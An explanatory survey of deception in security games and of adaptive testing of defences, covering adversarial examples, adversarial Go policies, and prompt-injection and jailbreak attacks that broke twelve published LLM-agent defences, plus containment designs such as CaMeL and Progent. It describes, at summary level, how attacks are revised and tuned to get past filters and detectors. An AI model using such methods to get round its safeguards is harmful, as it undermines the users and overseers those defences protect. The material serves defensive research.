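The menu works only if the poacher has to keep behaving like the type he is imitating. Otherwise, a type-A poacher who had convinced the rangers that he was type B could go back to raiding area 1 and get 1 a round. The model rules this out by assuming that he always responds as the imitated type would. In practice, the rangers would have to notice the change and return to the stricter patrol quickly enough to make the switch unprofitable, and even that wouldn't deter a poacher planning one last raid.

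The defender also needs a complete list of types and a probability for each, and the menu can be hard to compute. The defender could quickly find the best policy for each type separately if there were no deception, but deception makes the policies interact, because each one affects which types want to imitate which others. Gan and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees 1/n of the best possible payoff when there are n types, so only a tenth with ten types. They prove that guaranteeing substantially more is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable when there are only a few types, or when the defender may draw at random from several policies for each apparent type and considers only menus under which no type gains by imitating another.

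### Reacting slowly

An opponent who misleads a learning defender gives up some reward now for a gain later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) describes how the defender can exploit this by waiting before it acts on what it has seen. The wait delays the opponent's gain, so an opponent who values future rewards less than immediate ones has less to gain from misleading the defender.

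They write γ for the opponent's discount factor, which may reflect impatience or the chance that he won't be around. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the defender ignores each response for D rounds. The most that a false response can gain him is then

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

He will therefore never choose a response that costs him more than this today.

The type-A poacher gave up 0.8 in a test round to gain 1 in every later round. Suppose the rangers run one such test and then change their patrol permanently. If they change it in the next round and γ is 0.9, the lie is worth 9 to him, far more than the 0.8 he gave up. If they wait 24 rounds, it is worth just under 0.8, so he has no reason to lie. At γ = 0.99, they would have to wait 481 rounds to remove his incentive.

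The rangers could shorten the wait by choosing a test in which a poacher loses more by lying. If they spent 51% of their time in area 1 instead of 60%, a type-A poacher would lose 1.28 by passing as type B, and a delay of 20 rounds would be enough at γ = 0.9. But a real type B only barely prefers area 2 under that patrol, so a small mistake would make him look like type A.

Delay deters an opponent only from lies that would lose him a lot. When he is nearly indifferent between two responses, he can still give the wrong one and lose almost nothing, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate errors wherever a small change in policy would change his best response. Haghtalab and colleagues designed Clinch to do this for security games with n targets. Earlier methods solved a separate problem for each target and needed a number of observations that grew with n³. Clinch looks for a single cautious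 allocation of guards that solves all these problems at once, and the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to n.

Delay hurts the defender more when the opponent is more patient. The bound on regret includes a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An organised gang that plans for years may have a γ close to 0.999, and the method helps little against an opponent who doesn't discount at all. The defender must also know γ or try several delays at once, which Haghtalab and colleagues show how to do in some games, but with higher regret. Delay also means acting on old information. The poacher's type in the earlier example changes with market prices, so a defender that waited 481 rounds might be responding to last year's prices.

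The opponent also has to believe that the defender will wait, because the defender would like to use an honest answer as soon as it gets one. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that withholds the opponent's responses from the defender until the delay has passed. The block method also slowed the defender down, but only so that the opponent could forget the defender's earlier actions.

### Noticing that no model fits

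The defender may be unable to list the opponent's possible types because the opponent reasons more deeply. For instance, a level-k reasoner has no model of an opponent at a higher level. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that such a reasoner can still notice that something is wrong.

One simulation used an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes the sender is either greedy or random. Refusing low offers makes a greedy sender raise them but has no effect on a random sender's offers, so the receiver should accept everything a random sender offers.

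A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts his offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Bayesian updating doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of offers, including a long run of low ones.

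Alon and colleagues add two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical of any sender the receiver can model. The receiver compresses the series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with simulated series. Repetitive offers compress too well to be random. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it should expect from that kind of sender. If no modelled sender passes both checks, the receiver stops trying to predict the actual sender and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. In a zero-sum game, it would switch to its maximin strategy instead.

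Refusing everything hurts the receiver too, but the sender can foresee it and so has a reason to deceive less. In one setting, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But a smaller ratio doesn't always mean the receiver is better off. Some settings of the two checks cut the receiver's earnings by more than half, and strict settings often made it break off the game with a sender who really was random. The best settings against one deceptive sender were not the best against another. A sender who knows how the checks work can also vary his offers just enough to pass them, although this limits how much he can take.

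Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must eventually stop imitating, because otherwise the victim's response to the imitated behaviour would be the right one. The type-A poacher is a counterexample. He always behaves exactly like type B, and the rangers earn exactly what they expect from type B, so neither check would flag him. He still gains because his true payoffs differ from type B's. Anomaly detection is useful against an opponent who builds up a false belief and then exploits it, but not against one who profits from the imitation itself.

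### When to ignore the evidence

Another game from Gan and colleagues shows how much a naive learner can lose. The defender chooses between a strict and a lenient policy against two equally common types of opponent. With the strict policy, the defender earns 1 against type B and nothing against type A. With the lenient policy, the defender does slightly better against type A, earning 0.01, but earns the same 0.01 against a type B opponent who behaves like type A. Type B gains by posing as type A, because he gets 0.8 if the defender responds with the lenient policy and only 0.2 under the strict one.

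A defender that learns each opponent's apparent type is lenient to everyone and earns 0.01. A defender that ignores apparent type and is always strict earns 0.5 on average. Learning would be better only if about 99% of type-B opponents were honest, because the defender gains little from treating type A correctly and loses a lot when it is lenient to type B.

In the poaching example, by contrast, naive learning never does worse than ignoring the evidence. The best single patrol against a mixture of both types earns 0, and learning also earns 0 if every type-A poacher lies. It earns more if some of them are honest, perhaps because they don't expect to return. Whether to ignore the evidence therefore depends on how much the defender would lose to a successful lie, how much it would gain from an honest answer, and how many opponents are likely to lie. The question hardly arises in a zero-sum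 game, because the maximin strategy is already optimal and the opponent's behaviour can reveal only his mistakes.

Suppose a defender commits to a menu of policies, one for each apparent type of opponent, chosen so that no opponent gains by lying about its type. Gan and colleagues prove that the best such menu is at least as good for the defender as the best single policy, because using the same policy for every type is one such menu. A defender that can commit to a menu, and can compute a good one, therefore has no reason to discard the evidence about types altogether. But a defender that would in practice adjust its policy to whatever it had just learned may do better not to collect that evidence.

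## Testing defences against adaptive attacks

Counting how many past attacks get through a new defence estimates V(π', R(π)), the defence's value against old behaviour, because the attackers chose those attacks with earlier defences in mind, or with none. The designer needs V(π', R(π')), the defence's value against attackers who have adapted to it.

Suppose attackers can write hostile emails in two styles, and 90% of the emails on record use style A. A designer is choosing between two filters:

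| Filter | Style A gets through | Style B gets through | Recorded attacks that get through | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Broad | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the recorded data, the narrow filter looks four times as good as the broad one. But once attackers learn that style A never works against the narrow filter, they all switch to style B, and half of their emails get through.

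An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. In an adaptive evaluation, testers look for such attacks to estimate R(π') before real attackers reveal it. A successful attack proves the defence can fail. If the testers find none, either the defence is strong or they didn't search well enough.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Around 2013, researchers found that they could make image classifiers err by altering a picture very slightly. Researchers then proposed many defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that other researchers regularly broke these defences, including ones from leading conferences, with variants of simple, known attacks. Algorithms that needed little compute found the alterations far better than any person could.

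The partial exception was adversarial training, which chooses the classifier's parameters φ to solve

min_φ E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(h_φ(x + δ), y)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, h_φ is the classifier, L is its loss, and δ is an alteration no larger than ε. The inner step finds the alteration that most increases the current classifier's loss, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to withstand it. A maximin strategy follows the same reasoning. Training on a stored set of altered images skips the inner step, and the resulting protection quickly fails against adaptive attacks. Even the full method protects only against the kinds of alteration it searches during training.

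Another type of defence looks for suspicious behaviour over time. An attacker who sees only the classifier's final answers must usually submit many similar images, so a system called Blacklight detects and rejects such series. Attackers then learned to use the rejections as feedback. In *Adversarial Markov Games*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) trained attacks that evaded Blacklight even without that feedback. They also trained a defence that fully withstood the earlier feedback-based attack. They conclude that both sides should learn from each other during a test, because "a defense is trustworthy only insofar the adversary is optimal". Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

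### Twelve defences for language models

A language model agent can read email, browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a message it has to summarise. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model's rules.

Developers often test defences against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations to find wording changes that would help. Others used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write attacks, or repeatedly varied the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

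| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |
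| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, as few as 1% of injections succeeded against these two. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

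The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since the outside material must then have prompted them. Attackers who knew nothing about this check still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew how it worked. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that worked for fully informed attackers. Designers following Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that attackers know the design, would have planned for the 95% rate.

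Human attackers remain hard to replace. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program.

Nasr and colleagues published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight of the defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

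### Letting the attacker try again

An attacker who fails once can study the response and revise the attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this matters in 21 invented scenarios, such as one where a model must keep a password secret. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not.

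| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' summary for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The share of successful attacks was still rising when the contests ended.

Extra attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those without this history won none. In these scenarios at least, the attackers succeeded because they revised their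 attacks.

The researchers also replayed 62 series of attacks that had succeeded. These worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had first beaten, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. A designer who tested a new model on attacks collected from an old one could badly underestimate the danger. Attacks could also transfer much better in one direction than the other. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

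Adaptive tests can also show that a defence helps. One defence was a paragraph instructing the model to trust its main task over later text that contradicted it. Adding this paragraph reduced successful attacks from 110 in 270 contests to 70. In the two scenarios where attackers invented an authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 to none. But attackers obtained the secret password in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

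Giving the defender a memory also helped, reducing successful attacks from 31 in 54 contests to 17. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory, successes fell to 8. The samples are small, but the results suggest that testers can adapt an attack badly, so a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

All these contests took place in text, without real tools, and models wrote all the attacks. Skilled people might find attacks that these models missed or refused to produce.

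### Game-playing agents and their next opponent

Games allow a cleaner test because it is clear who won. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. If self-play reached a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, even a specially trained opponent could not exploit the agent. But self-play only approximates an equilibrium, and the remaining weaknesses can be large.

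*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes attacks on agents that had learned to control simulated human figures in games such as a penalty shootout. The researchers trained opponents against a fixed copy of each agent, for less than 3% as long as the agent had trained. In the shootout, the new goalkeeper won by lying on the ground in positions that confused the kicker, without touching the kicker. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the kicker, the kicker did worse against normal goalkeepers but much better against this one.

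Gleave and colleagues then retrained the agents against the opponents that had beaten them. This stopped the known opponent and barely weakened ordinary play, but repeating the attack produced another opponent that won, this time by tripping the agent up. Gleave sees the change of tactics as a sign of progress, since the new opponent had to interfere physically with the agent.

The agents in those games played worse than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the attacking program. It steers KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the same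 method.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one, starting some training games from positions that resembled the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent, but after further training that opponent won up to 92% of games, using 8% as much computing as the defence. More thinking time gave KataGo only partial protection. A similar opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps per move.

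For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. Each new defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 search steps. Another attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 steps using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the training had made the defender harder to beat.

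Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer to test whether the old design caused the weakness. The new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent. They now suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions an unusual opponent would create.

Defenders may have even fewer reliable options outside two-player games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks in settings with several parties, including the video game StarCraft II, and finds that simple retraining is a poor defence. Another defence, PATROL, works well in zero-sum games between one agent and one adversary, but it also assumes that the defender has some prior knowledge.

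Retraining against the latest attack resembles retraining a classifier on its latest data, and it may not end at a performatively stable policy. The results in Go are still somewhat encouraging, because over the nine rounds of training, learning to stop new attacks took only one-eighteenth of the computing needed to find them. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually let a defender train against enough of them.

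### How realistic are the attackers?

Attackers in these tests often have advantages that real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and in their attacks on detectors, the search program could see the detector's confidence scores. They argue that they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and that a defence which a cluster of processors can break in a day is far less secure than good encryption. The human attackers in their competition also succeeded with limited information about the defended system.

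Real attackers can also spread the cost of finding an attack over many victims. If the search costs $10,000 and each use of the attack brings in $50, the attacker breaks even after 200 uses. A defender whose system is unusual and holds little of value is safer, because attackers would have to recover the whole cost from that one target.

A defence that attackers can sometimes beat may still deter them. As with ransomware, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the gain. Lowering that chance from 50% to 5% deters anyone who would gain between 2 and 20 times the cost of an attempt. This protection is worth little if attempts are almost free, and more if the defender can lock attackers out after a few failures. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

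The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive injections in programming tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The paper describes this as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty, but if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some targets resisted much better than others, and the average doesn't show which.

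The attack success rates in the study of 12 defences are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat that defence, and they say they didn't set out to rank the defences. PIGuard, at 71%, is therefore not necessarily safer than a detector at 90%. Designers who want to compare two defences need to give the same attackers the same budget against both, and report how the attacks' success rate grows with that budget.

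A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is still not good evidence of safety. The set is useful as an easy first check, because a defence that fails against well-known attacks doesn't need a more demanding test.

### Limiting what an attack can achieve

A designer can also assume that some injections will fool the model, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. The aim, as with a maximin strategy, is to keep V(π, r) acceptable for every attack r. If the restrictions cover everything an attacker could do, the designer doesn't need to predict the attacker's response, R(π).

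CaMeL, a system from 2025, separates planning from reading by using two language models. One turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which actions the agent will take. The other reads emails and web pages but can't change the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before an action takes effect. Five of the researchers who broke the 12 defences helped develop CaMeL.

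Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise today's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward a contract to a stranger. The program has no step for sending email, so the agent can't forward the contract, even if the second model follows the instruction. The email could still make the summary false, because the second model has to read it to write the summary.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack and stopped every injection of the kinds it was built to stop. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

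Progent doesn't change how the agent plans, but checks each action against a list of permissions. Its developers report that it reduced the success rate of injection attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so the low success rates for CaMeL and Progent could be misleading, as the earlier ones were.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran a small adaptive test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly weak model that anyone can download. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this a single data point, since they used only one adaptive design and no automated optimisation. The adaptive attack also can't be the best available, because ordinary injections succeeded more often against Progent.

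*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks understate how much usefulness such systems lose. A plan made before the agent has read anything can fail as soon as a program is missing or a service has changed, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions. Letting outside material influence the plan restores flexibility but also lets attackers influence it again. Progent has this weakness because a language model that reads unrestricted outside text can update the agent's permissions.

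Xiang and colleagues suggest allowing revisions if a separate model approves them without seeing the raw text that might contain an injection. They would refer ambiguous cases to a person, such as when a web page tells a programming agent to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious. People often follow such advice without checking it, so no simple rule can determine when an agent should do the same.

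The least favourable evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent's rules and a CaMeL-style control to an agent that types free-form commands into a computer, and tested both on five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent's rules also cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where it was measured, while the CaMeL-style control reduced it less. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. A command line lets an agent do almost anything, so it is harder to restrict than a set of separate tools, and a control that works well with one may not work with the other.

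Whether a control is worth the loss of usefulness depends on how often attacks come and how much harm they do. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection and half of these would succeed against an unrestricted agent. A control that stops them all but leaves seven more tasks in every hundred unfinished, like CaMeL on AgentDojo, prevents one successful attack per 2,000 tasks and leaves 140 more tasks unfinished. It is worth using if a successful attack does more harm than 140 finished tasks do good, as a large fraudulent payment might. But the attack rate also depends on how attackers respond to the agent. If they found the unrestricted agent easy to fool and put injections in one task in 100, the control would be worth using once an attack did more harm than 14 finished tasks do good.
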